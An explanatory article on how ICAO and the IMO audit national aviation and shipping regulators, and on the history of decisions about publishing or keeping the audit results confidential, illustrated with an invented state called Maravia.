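# Publishing or keeping confidential the audits of national safety regulators

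## How international bodies audit national safety regulators

In an oversight audit, an international organisation sends a team to a country to inspect the government authority that licenses and supervises the country's airlines or ships. Two United Nations agencies run large audit schemes. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), which has 193 member states, has audited national aviation authorities since 1999 under its Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme (USOAP). The International Maritime Organization (IMO), which administers the main treaties on ship safety and marine pollution, audits shipping authorities under the IMO Member State Audit Scheme (IMSAS), which became compulsory in 2016. ICAO kept its early results secret and began publishing results after a decision in 2006, while the IMO has largely left the audited state to decide whether to release its results to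 the public.

### Why the regulator needs an audit of its own

Countries can't take apart every foreign airliner that lands, so they rely on certificates. Under Article 33 of the Chicago Convention of 1944, ICAO's founding treaty, states recognise each other's airworthiness certificates and crew licences so long as the issuing state applies standards at or above the international minimum. Similarly, foreign ports generally accept a ship's certificates from the country whose flag it flies unless an inspector has clear grounds for doubt. A certificate is about as reliable as the office that issued it, but foreign authorities can't tell from the document if that office has only four inspectors for a hundred aircraft, or if its inspectors have no legal right to go on board.

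ICAO's *Doc 9734 part A*, a manual on setting up national oversight, defines safety oversight as the state's function of ensuring that people and organisations in aviation comply with "safety-related national laws and regulations". The audit measures how well the state does this. ICAO stresses that it does not directly audit airlines or airports, and refers travellers with doubts about an airline to advisories from national and regional authorities.

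The Chicago Convention obliges states to notify ICAO when their rules or practices differ from an international standard, but this self-reporting worked badly. Blumenkron's (2009) McGill University law thesis, *Implications of Transparency in the International Civil Aviation Organization's Universal Safety Oversight*, traces complaints about missing notifications back to ICAO's Assembly of 1953. ICAO began checking for itself in the 1990s, and in 45 voluntary assessments it found an alarming gap between what states had notified and what they did. Mandatory audits followed, and by the start of 2025 ICAO had carried out audit work in 187 states, which together oversee 99% of international air traffic.

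The IMO began auditing states later, with a voluntary scheme in 2006, and audits became a treaty obligation in 2016. In August 2026 it announced the end of its first mandatory cycle, with 168 states audited (IMO, 2026). A second cycle begins in July 2027.

### What the auditors measure

ICAO divides a state's oversight system into eight critical elements. The table describes each in plain words and gives its average score across 159 states at the end of 2024, taken from ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Approach*.

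| Critical element | What the state must have or do | Average, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Primary aviation legislation | An aviation law, including access for inspectors to aircraft, premises and records | 78.3% |
| 2. Specific operating regulations | Detailed national rules in line with the international standards | 74.9% |
| 3. State system and functions | An authority with stated duties, enough qualified staff and enough money | 72.6% |
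| 4. Qualified technical personnel | Minimum qualifications, training and training records for technical staff | 63.2% |
| 5. Technical guidance, tools and safety-critical information | Manuals, procedures, equipment and transport for inspectors, and guidance for industry | 71.7% |
| 6. Licensing, certification, authorization and approval | A documented check before a person or company may start an aviation activity | 74.0% |
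| 7. Surveillance | Planned, continuing inspection of everyone who holds a licence or certificate | 63.1% |
| 8. Resolution of safety issues | A documented process for getting problems fixed in good time, by enforcement if need be | 57.1% |

ICAO calls the first five "establishment" elements, which cover what a state has to set up, and the last three "implementation" elements, which cover what the state does with what it has set up. Resolution of safety issues has the lowest average. States seem to find it easier to pass an aviation law than to show that somebody followed a known defect through to its repair.

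To arrive at these figures the auditors work through a standard list of protocol questions, 790 of them in the edition that ICAO used from 2022 to 2024. Each question belongs to one critical element and to one of eight subject areas, such as airworthiness or accident investigation. The answer is "satisfactory", "not satisfactory" or "not applicable", and every "not satisfactory" goes with a finding, the auditors' documented conclusion that the state does not meet a requirement. The summary score, which ICAO calls effective implementation, is a simple fraction:

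effective implementation (%) = satisfactory questions ÷ applicable questions × 100

Suppose an invented state, Maravia, builds no aircraft, so 90 of the 790 questions do not apply to it. If the auditors mark 490 of the other 700 satisfactory, Maravia scores 70% and has 210 findings to address.

Every question counts equally in that fraction. A gap in the training records lowers Maravia's score as much as the lack of any power to ground an unsafe airline, so two states at 70% may have very different problems. ICAO partly compensates for this with a separate score for "priority" questions, which have a significant bearing on operational safety. A low priority score can indicate a higher risk of the urgent problems described below.

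In shipping, auditors use the IMO Instruments Implementation Code to judge how effectively a state administers the mandatory IMO treaties it has joined. These treaties cover subjects including safety of life at sea, seafarer training, collision rules, tonnage and pollution. The IMO Assembly adopted the Code in November 2013, according to IMO's *Historic background*. The Code is organised by the roles a state can have at sea. A flag state is responsible for the ships on its own register, a port state checks foreign ships that call, and a coastal state looks after the waters off its shore. A common part covers what all three roles need, such as national legislation, record-keeping and regular reviews of the state's own performance.

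### One audit from questionnaire to follow-up

Blumenkron sets out the timetable in ICAO's 2006 audit manual. ICAO later moved much of the paperwork onto a web platform, and since 2013 it has run the programme as "continuous monitoring", choosing which states to visit partly by risk. The order of events is still recognisable, and Maravia can serve as an example.

ICAO notifies Maravia about a year before the visit, and the two sign a memorandum of understanding. Maravia fills in the State Aviation Activity Questionnaire, which describes its aviation sector and how the state supervises it, and a checklist that compares its national rules with the international standards. It can now also assess itself against the protocol questions and upload its evidence. These documents and the auditors' notes are the working papers of the audit.

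The team then arrives, holds an opening meeting, reviews files and procedures, and briefs a national coordinator every day. Suppose the auditors ask what followed last year's inspections of Maravia's largest airline. The inspectors had logged fourteen defects, but the files contain no record of whether anyone checked the repairs. The auditors would then make a finding under the eighth critical element. They do not have to prove that the airline left the defects unrepaired, because ICAO identifies a deficiency wherever it cannot obtain sufficient evidence of compliance.

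ICAO has a faster procedure for more serious problems, which it calls significant safety concerns. It declares one when a state lets a company that does not meet the minimum requirements keep operating, creating an immediate risk to international aviation. Under the 2006 procedure, ICAO had to officially notify the state within fifteen days of the end of the visit. If the state did not resolve the concern, ICAO posted it on a secure website for all member states.

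Ordinary findings take longer. Under the 2006 timetable, the team had 90 days to send Maravia an interim report. Maravia then had 60 days to return its comments and a corrective action plan, which lists the steps it intends to take to fix each deficiency, with dates. It might plan to hire two more airworthiness inspectors by March and set up a system for tracking defects by June. ICAO had another 60 days to complete the final report, Maravia had 30 days to make any last comments, and ICAO had 30 more days to publish. These periods add up to about nine months from the visit.

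ICAO judges whether the plan would resolve the findings. Once Maravia has completed a step, it uploads evidence for ICAO to check. ICAO can check a new law or written procedure from headquarters, but to check practice on the ground it sends a follow-up team on what it calls a Coordinated Validation Mission. If ICAO accepts the evidence, it closes the finding and Maravia's score rises from 490 out of 700 to 491, a gain of one seventh of a percentage point.

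An IMO audit produces similar documents. IMO's *Member State Audit Scheme* lists an executive summary report, a corrective action plan and, later, the state's comments on its progress with that plan. From time to time, the IMO secretariat also combines the results of several audits in a consolidated audit summary report, which has no counterpart in Maravia's ICAO file. This report omits the states' names and gives the findings, the root causes the states identified, and the remedies they took or proposed.

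### Four questions about disclosure

These audits involve so many documents that a disclosure rule has to settle what is released, to whom, when, and who decides, not just whether the audit is published or confidential.

The documents differ greatly in how much they reveal. Working papers reveal the most, including weaknesses that a state admitted but the auditors never turned into findings. A full report describes each finding. A corrective action plan includes deadlines, so anyone with a copy can see when the government misses one. A score reduces hundreds of answers to one number, an urgent warning covers a single danger, and an anonymous digest describes common failings without identifying where they occurred.

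An audit document can be released to other member states, usually on a secure website, or to the public. Release to member states may reach few people in each government. Under the rules of its first audit cycle, the IMO gave full access to other states' audit reports to only one authorised person per government.

Timing matters because a weakness may last a week or ten years. The fifteen-day timeline for an urgent notification and the nine-month timeline for a full report serve different purposes. Digests can take even longer, and the IMO's sixth digest, from October 2023, covered two audits from 2021 and five from 2022. Audit results can also become outdated. Of the 187 states that ICAO had audited by the end of 2024, only 159 had received any activity under continuous monitoring. The results on file for the other 28 or so are probably at least a decade old.

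The decision to release audit documents can rest with the members collectively, through a standing rule, or with the audited state, case by case, and it can differ between documents. ICAO's *Evolution of the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme (USOAP) Continuous Monitoring Approach* (2025) contains draft procedures that set access according to who produced the document. What a state uploads, such as its self-assessment or corrective action plans, stays between the state and ICAO unless the state authorises release to other governments. What ICAO produces, including findings, final reports and scores, is open to all member states without further permission. ICAO has allowed more flexibility for some voluntary exercises. Its *Safety Monitoring* records two voluntary assessments of national safety programmes in 2018, one confidential and one not. A state may also have to decide before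 the audit, under prior authorization, whether its report may be released, and so commits itself without knowing what the auditors will find.

Maravia's audit could be handled under either of two hypothetical regimes. In the first, a standing rule puts every state's score on a public website, broken down by critical element, along with any unresolved urgent warning, but only governments receive the full reports. A journalist in Maravia's capital can see that the country scores 70% overall and 50% on resolving safety issues, but she cannot find out why. In the second regime, there are no scores, and each state decides beforehand whether to release its full report. Maravia agrees, so the journalist can read about the fourteen defects and the missing follow-up. The country next door refused, so her colleague there has only an anonymous digest that may or may not include his government's failings.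 Both regimes could fairly be called transparent, but under the first the public learns a little about every state, while under the second it learns a great deal about only the willing states, which may well be the ones with less to hide.

"Transparent" can also describe either the audit procedure or its results. ICAO publishes its audit plans twice a year, and it says that standardised protocol questions ensure transparency and fairness. A state can therefore know well ahead what the auditors will ask and how they will mark the answers, which is useful to it even if all the results stay confidential. The official language uses the word in both senses. The USOAP principle of "transparency and disclosure", as Blumenkron quotes it, calls for an audit process "open for examination by all concerned parties" and, separately, for full disclosure of final reports. Blumenkron reads "concerned parties"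 as the audited state and ICAO, so the first half of the principle does not open the process to the public. The IMO also lists "transparency and disclosure" among its principles, for a scheme that released reports in accordance with the audited state's authorization.

The dispute is about the results of publishing audits. Supporters of publication expect it to press governments to reform, and this pressure matters more because, as Blumenkron points out, ICAO's Council has no power to impose sanctions. Supporters of confidentiality expect states to hide fewer weaknesses from auditors they trust to keep the findings private. Both expectations are plausible, and a rule that releases some documents and withholds others can try to satisfy both.

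## How ICAO came to publish its aviation audit results

ICAO's first safety assessments, in the 1990s, were voluntary and strictly confidential. According to Blumenkron, ICAO promised secrecy so that states would trust its auditors. By July 2008, every state it had audited had agreed to some form of publication. Most of the decisions in between concerned what governments could read about each other, and the public was given access later and to much less information.

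### Summaries for other governments

In 1997 the directors general of civil aviation, who head the national aviation authorities, recommended that ICAO write fuller summaries of its assessments so that a government could judge from them how well another state supervised its aviation. They also wanted each state to have a reasonable time to fix its deficiencies before ICAO disclosed them, a condition that reappeared in 2006.

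Their recommendation was not binding, but the ICAO Assembly, where all member states sit, took up the idea in 1998 as it replaced the voluntary assessments with compulsory audits. Thirty-seven European states asked for timely publication of the summaries. Canada, Mexico and the United States, joined by Bolivia, asked for enough detail to let a government form its own opinion and, if it saw a problem, open talks with the state concerned or act to protect aviation in its own territory. Fifty-three African states also wanted compulsory audits, along with technical help for states that asked for it, but they regarded the findings as confidential and expressed no intention of sharing them.

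Judging by these papers, 41 states favoured release and 53 apparently did not. The Assembly still adopted resolution A32-11 by consensus, calling for "greater transparency and increased disclosure" of audit results. Blumenkron takes the consensus as a sign that member states held similar views. It could equally mean that the text was vague enough for everyone to accept, because the Assembly did not decide which documents ICAO would release, in how much detail, or to whom. The Assembly also urged states to use the results only for safety purposes, which partly addressed the fear that competitors would use audits for commercial advantage.

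The details fell to the Council, ICAO's permanent governing body, which the Assembly elects from among the member states. The Council began cautiously, agreeing to post a regional and global analysis of the findings on a password-protected page. Even this worried the Air Navigation Commission, a technical body that works under the Council, and ICAO added several levels of protection.

In 2001 delegates to the Assembly discussed at length a proposal for a non-confidential summary of every completed audit, but passed no resolution on it. They asked only for ICAO to publish accounts of states that had solved major problems, so that others could learn from them. The Council went ahead anyway, and in 2002 ICAO opened a section of its secure website with summaries of all audits and follow-up visits, listed by state. Only governments and ICAO staff could read them. According to *Leading a Quest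 for Transparency* (Rosenkrans, 2007), ICAO had previously sent the summaries to governments by letter, so the website mainly made it easier to look up a state and compare it with others.

The legal scholar Michael Milde objected to how ICAO reached this decision. The Council then had 33 members and ICAO had 188, so fewer than 18% of the member states had decided for all of them. Milde doubted that such a decision could bind the rest. Blumenkron replies that many states share Council seats under rotation agreements. The five Nordic countries take turns, for example, as do the Maghreb states. If one counts every state in a rotation group along with the sitting members, the Council represented just over half of ICAO's membership, and it decided unanimously.

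This reply shows that the Council was more representative than its 33 seats suggest, but it doesn't fully answer a legal objection, because a state waiting for its turn on the Council has not voted for anything. Resolution A32-11 itself is probably the better answer, since the Assembly had ordered more disclosure without saying how, and the Council was the obvious body to work that out. The dispute soon mattered much less, because the Assembly itself took the next decision on access for governments, and ICAO asked each state to sign when it wanted to publish results to the world.

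### Full reports for governments

By the end of July 2004, two years after the summaries went online, ICAO had completed 153 follow-up visits and found that 36 states had made too little progress with their corrective action plans. France's representative on the Council complained that the number of such states was growing. He or she proposed that ICAO publish its audit reports in full and that the Council use Article 54(j) of the Chicago Convention to report safety deficiencies.

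France based its case on the Convention's rule about recognising foreign certificates. A government can't tell whether it must recognise another state's certificates unless it knows whether that state applies the minimum standards, and a short summary of the audit may not be enough to show this. France's representative added that no one could stop a state from acting against an airline it considered unsafe, and that France had already done so. On this view, releasing the full reports would give governments better evidence for using a power they already had.

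Article 54(j) requires the Council to report to the member states any infraction of the Convention and any failure to carry out the Council's recommendations or determinations. France wanted the Council to make such a report only after ICAO had tried every other means of getting the deficiencies fixed.

Blumenkron lists 18 other Council members that supported greater transparency, including Cameroon, Cuba, Mauritius and Nigeria. One speaker asked ICAO to deal with deficiencies multilaterally, without coercion or the threat of unilateral action. The question reached the Assembly later in 2004. The only two papers on disclosure, one from the European states and one from the United States and Canada, both supported it. The Assembly adopted two resolutions by consensus.

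Resolution A35-6 gave every member state access to the full final reports on the secure website and to relevant information from ICAO's database of findings. According to a note to the resolution, the reports contain the findings, the recommendations, the state's action plan and comments, and ICAO's comments on the plan. In resolution A35-7, the Assembly told the Council to design a procedure under Article 54(j) for informing all members when a state had significant shortcomings.

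At the Assembly, ICAO's members agreed to share the full final audit reports with each other, but not with the public. A few weeks later, in November 2004, the Air Navigation Commission, one of ICAO's expert bodies, rejected a proposal to publicly identify the 36 states that had made little progress, Rosenkrans reports.

The Council unanimously approved the warning procedure in June 2005. ICAO's secretariat had designed it around three hypothetical states. The first does badly in every audit because it has hardly any money or qualified staff, but it has few flights and its economy depends on them. The second struggles to manage its air navigation facilities. ICAO would offer both states help and issue no warning. The procedure is meant for the third, which has severe and persistent shortfalls, may have refused an audit, and has an aviation industry that is implausibly busy for such a weak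 authority.

Even for that state, warning the other members is the last step. ICAO first tries to get better information, such as who owns the aircraft on the state's register, and gives the state priority for assistance. If the state can't or won't cooperate, the case goes to the Council, which hears the state's explanations and makes a recommendation. The Council then reviews the case again with the state present, and informs the other members only if the state has done nothing. Eight risk indicators guide the decision, including failure to take part in an audit, failure to submit an acceptable corrective action plan, and more air traffic than the authority can oversee.

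The procedure had so many stages that it was unlikely to produce many warnings. The Council first considered a case under it in 2008, in closed session. Blumenkron argues that the procedure's force is political, because a government has to answer for its record in front of other governments. This pressure differs from that of publication, and it works only on states that care what the Council thinks of them.

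### The Montreal conference of March 2006

Six major fatal airline accidents occurred in August and September 2005. Assad Kotaite, the president of the ICAO Council, took them as a sign that the weaknesses auditors had been finding since 1999 were still there. In *No Room for Complacency* (Kotaite, 2006), he gives this as his reason for proposing a special conference of the directors general. The conference met in Montreal from 20 to 22 March 2006, with 566 participants from 153 states and 26 international organisations.

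The secretariat proposed to put the final audit reports on ICAO's public website for the industry and anyone else to read. ICAO had carried out the audits under agreements that kept the full reports confidential, so each director general would have to authorise the release after consulting the government.

The papers that states submitted show that opinion had moved towards openness since 1998, but only as far as sharing audit reports among governments. The same 53 African states that had treated audit findings as confidential in 1998 now accepted that every government should receive the reports through the secure website. They did not want ICAO to go further, though they encouraged each state to pass on relevant safety information to its own public. The Latin American states worried about misuse and asked ICAO to monitor it. Even the European paper, presented by Austria, asked only for release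 to all member states.

Seychelles made the most detailed case for delay in *Transparency and Sharing of Safety Information* (2006). The paper says that the audit programme had been running for only about five years and had just adopted a new, unproven method. Other countries were already beginning to use audit results to blacklist airlines, so a mistake by the auditors could do serious economic harm. The paper also objects that the audits checked for documented systems and procedures, which a state could have without supervising anyone well. It says that some African states with poor safety records had far better audit results than leading regulators. A report could also be out of date by the time people read it, because the state might have fixed many of the problems found. Seychelles recommended waiting until the end of the next audit round, then releasing the reports together with up-to-date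 action plans.

These are good objections, but they support different conclusions. Stale findings are a reason to publish updates alongside the report, and the conference did give states the right to add their own comments. The complaint about paper systems is harder to answer. If a weak authority can score above a strong one, publishing the score misleads people, and the state's comments won't correct that. However, the score would also mislead governments, which could already read the reports by 2006. The complaint is therefore more an argument against relying on the audits at all than against putting them on a public website.

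In the debate, six African states, Panama and Cuba spoke against public release. FlightGlobal reported from the meeting that they wanted governments to share the results but feared that publication would put their airlines or tourist industries at a disadvantage. Cuba's position was consistent with its support for France in 2004, when the Assembly opened the reports only to governments.

After a break for informal talks, Kotaite offered a compromise that gave states two years to bring their oversight up to the required minimum before the results had to be public. He mentioned that 24 states had already signed their consent, and that Bill Voss, the head of ICAO's Air Navigation Bureau, was waiting in his office for the rest to sign. Within half an hour, states that had just spoken against publication were supporting it. Many asked for money and expertise to make the improvements. The World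 Bank and the European Commission then announced they would support only states that signed the disclosure agreement.

In FlightGlobal's account, the donors made their announcement after the objectors had changed sides, which suggests that it didn't buy the agreement. But delegates may have heard about it during the break, and it may have helped to keep the objectors from changing back. The two-year delay seems to have mattered more at the time, because it gave states a deadline for fixing their failings instead of exposing them immediately. Voss expected the deadline to worry "a bunch of states and capitals" into finding the political will to improve. He also appealed to states that were proud of their record, saying that secrecy "hides the heroes" and naming Tanzania and Cape Verde as countries that had improved massively with very little investment.

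The conference set the deadline at 23 March 2008 and decided that, as a penalty for missing it, ICAO would publish the names of states that had not authorised release. Sixteen months earlier the Air Navigation Commission had refused to name states for failing to correct their deficiencies. Naming a state for withholding consent was easier to accept, probably because it didn't judge the safety of the state's aviation and the state could get off the list by signing a consent. Readers could still draw their own conclusions about why a government had refused. Flight International described the early consents as "casting a shadow" over the states that delayed.

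In their declaration, the directors general committed to disclosing "information on the results" of their audits. This was much looser than the secretariat's proposal to publish the final reports, and it let a state release very little. The Council endorsed the declaration, and according to Blumenkron this endorsement gave it legal effect. ICAO also changed the agreement that a state signs before an audit to let ICAO post a chart of the state's results on its public website. For later audits, states therefore gave permission before they knew what the chart would show.

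### What the states agreed to show

States consented faster than ICAO had hoped. Voss had guessed that about 50 would sign by the end of the conference, but about 70 did, according to ICAO's *Directors General of Civil Aviation Agree on Greater Transparency* (2006). The pace then slowed. Flight International reported around 100 later in 2006, but Rosenkrans counted 87 at the end of the year, so the magazine's figure was probably too high.

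When the deadline passed, ICAO carried out its threat. In a press release on 28 March 2008, it named the six states that had not consented to publication: Iran, Kazakhstan, Kiribati, Sierra Leone, Swaziland and Zimbabwe. These states had held out for two years, but they agreed within four months of being named, and on 16 July ICAO announced that all audited states had consented. At that time, ICAO had not yet audited Afghanistan, Burundi, Iraq or Somalia.

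States consented to very different levels of disclosure. Of the 87 that had consented by the end of 2006, 70 had posted at least an executive summary of one or two pages, and 17 had agreed only to the release of results from the new audit round. Summary audit reports were available for 35 states. Graphs for 64 states showed how far each fell short on the critical elements, in percentages to two decimal places. ICAO warned readers not to treat the graphs as complete or current, since they reflected only a state's progress on the recommendations from its first audit.

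Sixteen governments used their right to comment. China, for example, reported that its technical staff for safety oversight had grown from 448 in 2001 to 966 in 2006. Australia had already gone well beyond a one-page summary by putting its entire confidential report from 1999 on a government website. ICAO's rules had never prohibited states from doing this.

By July 2008 the public could download results from the audit round then under way for 28 of ICAO's 190 member states. AeroSafety World (2008), the magazine of the Flight Safety Foundation, found that only 14 of these states had posted a final report, while the other 14 had posted just a chart. Another 47 had agreed to release a chart when it was ready, and a report from Mali was on its way. The round was due to run until 2010, so many states had no results to post yet. Among the 76 states whose choice was known, 61 (80%) had opted for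 the chart.

The final reports ran from 79 to 272 pages, averaging 152, and even these were abridged versions of what governments could read. The chart was a single page that rated each of the eight critical elements with a whole number from 1 to 10, next to the global average. Maravia's chart might have had a black square under 5 for its rating on resolving safety problems and a grey square under 6 for the global average. Readers could not have learned from it that inspectors had logged fourteen defects at the largest airline and kept no record of any repair.

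Several governments had been more open in the previous round, when 162 states gave their consent and 75 of them released a full summary report. The United Kingdom, France, Australia, Denmark, the Netherlands and Sweden were among the 75, but all six now chose only the chart. So did Tanzania, one of the two heroes in Voss's account. France had argued in the Council for publishing complete reports, and the Netherlands had asked ICAO, after a runway accident in 2003, to look into how the public could see audit results.

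States did not explain their decisions on ICAO's website, so their reasons can only be guessed at. Governments may have become more secretive once audits were actually being published, but the options had also changed. The earlier summary report was longer than a page and shorter than a book, and the new round offered nothing of that length. A government that had been happy to release a summary might have hesitated over 150 pages of findings. However, Indonesia, Jordan, Sudan, and Trinidad and Tobago had posted nothing from the first round and now released full reports. The states that did so were not only the best performers. Indonesia's report was the longest of all, and the auditors found 45% of the requirements lacking there, against an average of 40% in the 66 states they had audited by then.

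Blumenkron notes that some states could also choose whether to publish their audit from the first round or the new one, and that governments generally picked the one that made them look better. For readers comparing countries, this is a more serious flaw than the brevity of the charts, because two countries' results could come from different years and methods.

### How urgent warnings became public

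The conference had also asked for a quick way to handle significant safety concerns, which are problems too urgent to wait for a full report. In November 2006 the Council approved the fifteen-day procedure, which can lead to a warning to all governments on the secure website. It is separate from the Article 54(j) procedure, which deals with a state's whole record and its refusal to cooperate.

At first ICAO shared these warnings only with governments. At the end of April 2008 six states had unresolved concerns, meaning they were allowing an immediate risk to international aviation. ICAO did not tell the public which states they were, although its press release a month earlier had named the six states that had not signed a consent form.

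ICAO took almost six years to change this. In 2010 a high-level safety conference called greater openness towards travellers a "moral need". It recommended that ICAO work out how to share the concerns with the public in a form that would help them make an informed decision about the safety of air travel. The Council approved a process, the Assembly endorsed it in 2013, and ICAO has posted unresolved concerns on its public website since January 2014, according to ICAO's *Acknowledging Progress Achieved on the Recommendations of the HLSC 2010* (2014). ICAO's annual report *Strategic Objective — Safety — Safety Monitoring* gives the same starting date.

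ICAO keeps each warning public until it accepts that the state has dealt with the immediate risk. In December 2012, ICAO identified a concern about how Haiti certified its airlines, and it did not withdraw the notice until October 2019 (ICAO, *Resolution of a Significant Safety Concern (SSC)*, 2019). At the end of 2024, nine concerns, one of them dating from 2018, remained unresolved in six states: Bhutan, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Ecuador, Liberia, Russia and Zimbabwe (ICAO, 2025).

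The notices probably don't help travellers decide much. ICAO attaches an explanation that a concern means the state's supervision is insufficient, and does not necessarily point to a deficiency in any airline, aircraft or airport. Travellers learn that the regulator has a problem but get no technical details. Those go to the state itself and to all other governments, so that they can take whatever action they think necessary.

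### Who can see what in 2026

An interactive viewer on ICAO's public website has replaced the one-page charts. Anyone can use it to look up a country's effective implementation scores and compare them with other countries' scores or the world average. ICAO's *Safety Audit* (2016), an earlier version of the viewer, already rated each audit area from 0 to 100% instead of from 1 to 10. Software developers can also get the scores directly from an ICAO data service. Governments have a separate online system that contains far more information. The table compares the two systems, using ICAO's public viewer and the draft data procedures that ICAO presented to its Assembly in 2025 and planned to add to its audit manual in 2026.

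| Information | What other governments can see | What ICAO's viewer shows the public |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | Overall and detailed scores, with a map of the questions the state failed | Scores by category, with the global average |
| Findings | Each finding, the evidence ICAO reviewed and the progress it has confirmed | Nothing |
| Final audit report | The published report | Nothing |
| Unresolved significant safety concern | Full technical details and the state's corrective action plan | The existence of the concern, with a general explanation |
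| Other corrective action plans | Their status and progress; the plan itself only if the state agrees | Nothing |
| The state's self-assessment | How much of it the state has completed; the answers only if the state agrees | Nothing |

The rules seem to give other governments less access to a state's corrective action plan than they did in 2004. Resolution A35-6 opened the final report to all governments, including the state's plan and ICAO's comments on it. Under the 2025 draft, other governments can follow a state's overall progress, but they may not be able to check whether it kept a particular promise on time unless the state releases its plan or the plan concerns an unresolved urgent warning.

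In 2011 the ICAO Council also tried to settle the old argument about misuse by approving a code of conduct under which governments may use shared safety information only to improve aviation safety, not to gain an economic advantage. The Assembly had urged the same in 1998. Misuse is still hard to identify, because a government that bans a foreign airline can nearly always give a safety reason, and may well have one, even if the ban also benefits its own carriers.

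The present rule is more uniform than the one of 2008, and in one respect it gives the public less information. The viewer provides the same kind of information about every country in it, so a government can no longer choose between a flattering old result and a harsher new one. But the viewer does not include the long reports that Indonesia and thirteen other states once released through ICAO's website. ICAO's separate security audits are even less open, with what ICAO's *Limited Transparency and Significant Security Concerns* calls a "limited level of transparency".

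## What the IMO keeps confidential and what changes in 2027

The IMO first made its audits more confidential, then more open. Its Assembly, made up of all member states, has adopted three sets of disclosure rules. Resolution A.974(24) set out the procedures for the voluntary scheme in 2005. Resolution A.1067(28) (IMO, 2013) set the terms of the compulsory scheme. Resolution A.1211(34) (IMO, 2025), adopted on 3 December 2025, rewrote those terms for a second round of audits, which starts in July 2027.

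Each audit produces two main reports. The final report describes every finding, and the executive summary report is shorter but still names the state. The table shows who else can read them, besides the audited state, the auditors and the IMO's Secretary-General.

| Rules | Executive summary report | Final report |
|---|---|---|
| 2005, voluntary audits | All member states | Confidential |
| 2013, compulsory audits | Governments or the public, but only if the state authorises release before the audit | Governments or the public, but only if the state authorises release before the audit |
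| 2025, second round | All member states; the public only if the state authorises it | All member states; the public only if the state authorises it |

The first set of rules gave governments an automatic right to each other's audit summaries, and the second removed it. From 2027, governments will have an automatic right to both the summaries and the full reports. The public will not gain an automatic right to either.

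### Compulsory audits with optional disclosure

According to IMO, 67 member states, two associate members and five dependent territories volunteered for an audit between September 2006 and December 2015. A government that didn't want other states to read its summary could choose not to volunteer. Amendments to the main shipping treaties made audits mandatory in 2016, but the 2013 rules let a state stop other governments from reading even the summary.

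Neither the 2013 resolution nor the IMO's history of the scheme gives a reason for tightening the clause on summaries. The IMO may have offered states more confidentiality in return for accepting compulsory audits, but this is only an inference. It fits the order of events. The IMO Council, an elected group of 40 states that runs the organisation between Assemblies, decided in 2009 to phase in compulsory audits. A working group then rewrote the rules, and the Council approved its draft in July 2013.

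The wording of the 2013 rules also suggests that the drafters expected many states to agree to release. The framework says a member state "is responsible for" authorising the release of its summary, its corrective action plan and its comments on progress, which sounds more like a duty than a choice. The model memorandum of cooperation, which a state and the IMO sign before an audit, contains a paragraph releasing the same three documents to either "all Member States of IMO" or "the public". A footnote makes the paragraph optional, so a government that wanted secrecy had to remove it. The paragraph does not cover the final report, so releasing that took a separate decision.

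Suppose that Maravia also runs a ship register, and that IMO auditors visited in 2018. Like many flag states, Maravia leaves most ship surveys to a private company, which the IMO calls a recognized organization. The auditors found that the maritime office had never checked the company's work. Maravia had deleted the optional paragraph, so the finding went only to Maravia, the audit team and the Secretary-General. A foreign port inspector who boarded a Maravian ship the next week could not have known about it.

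A state can wait to see its audit report and release it only if it is flattering, although the IMO's request for authorisation before the audit should in principle prevent this. The state can refuse beforehand and agree later, because the memorandum allows a separate authorisation process and the Council regularly asks audited states to release their reports.

A state that agreed beforehand may also be able to back out, because the memorandum lets it modify or cancel the agreement at any time with one month's written notice. The final report usually takes longer than a month, since it has to summarise a corrective action plan that the state has 90 days to write. Both ways to avoid publication remain in the 2025 version. The published reports are therefore likely to come disproportionately from states that did well.

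### What the anonymous digests can teach

The main product of the first round for readers without access to the named reports was the consolidated audit summary report, the IMO's anonymous digest. The secretariat issued the first one in September 2017. According to the IMO's list, the first six cover 18, 15, 17, 18, 7 and 7 audits, a total of 82, or about half of the audits in the first round.

A digest can show that a problem is common, which a single state's report cannot. If most of the audited states fail the same reporting requirement, the requirement itself may be unclear or unrealistic. An IMO sub-committee on implementation reviews the lessons from the digests and passes them to the committees that write the safety and pollution rules. The secretariat also uses them to decide what technical assistance to offer. Digests also include good practices, which a state can copy without knowing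 where they came from.

The first round of audits revealed common problems. IMO's *IMSAS Continuous Monitoring Mechanism (ICMM)* (2026), a booklet on the revised scheme, lists weak processes for making national legislation, too few qualified staff and poor coordination between the national bodies that deal with shipping. In several countries, the lack of a national maritime strategy made these problems worse.

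The digests are much less useful for judging a particular state. One might describe Maravia only as a flag state that did not monitor its recognized organization, with a shortage of staff as the root cause and a training course as the remedy. The port inspector still wouldn't know which ships to look at more closely. Maravia itself identified the root cause, and a government may find it easier to admit to a lack of staff than to a minister who protects the survey company. Maravia may have carried out the remedy or only proposed it. Each digest also covers a different set of states, so readers can't compare digests to see whether a state has improved.

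A well-informed reader could probably narrow down which state an anonymous finding is about, because the IMO publishes its audit schedule and the two most recent digests on its list cover only seven audits each. This would be easier if the finding concerned something unusual, such as a register run from an office abroad. From 2027 governments will be able to read the reports with the states named, so the anonymity will mainly affect everyone else.

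### The first round, 2016 to 2026

The IMO's announcement in August 2026 gave the first-round total as 168 member states. The Council's more exact count a month earlier, as IMO reported it, was 168 audits, of 165 member states and three associate members, which are territories such as Hong Kong and the Faroes. The announcement also put coverage at 94% of the membership, which fits the figure of 165. InterManager's *IMO Council, 137th Session* (2026), an account of the meeting by an association of ship managers, gives the number of member states as 176, and 165 is 93.75% of that.

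The Council welcomed the completion of the round, although two of the audits planned for 2026, in Eritrea and Yemen, had not yet taken place. It had already moved the audits of Iran and Israel to the start of the next round.

It is much less clear how many of these audits the public can read about. According to IMO's meeting summary, *Council, 133rd session (C 133), 18-22 November 2024* (2024), the Council encouraged audited states to let the secretariat publish their reports, including the final report. It did so again in July 2025 and July 2026, the last time "for full transparency". The summaries of those two meetings do not give the number of states that had agreed. Because the Council made the same request three years in a row, many states had probably not agreed, but they could be anything from a large minority to nearly all of those audited.

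A count of authorisations would also miss some disclosure, because the 2013 rules allowed a state to share details of its audit findings and its response directly, as Australia did with its ICAO report, rather than through the IMO.

ICAO's last six holdouts consented only after it had named them for missing a deadline. The IMO Council's appeals, as the Council summarised them, had no deadline or penalty, which suggests one reason they may achieve little.

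### Why the IMO changed the rules

The revision took more than six years. In July 2019 the Council considered a proposal for continuous monitoring that drew on similar programmes at other United Nations agencies, of which ICAO's is the obvious example. The pandemic then disrupted the work. A working group of member states met three times between October 2023 and March 2025, and the Council approved its text in July 2025.

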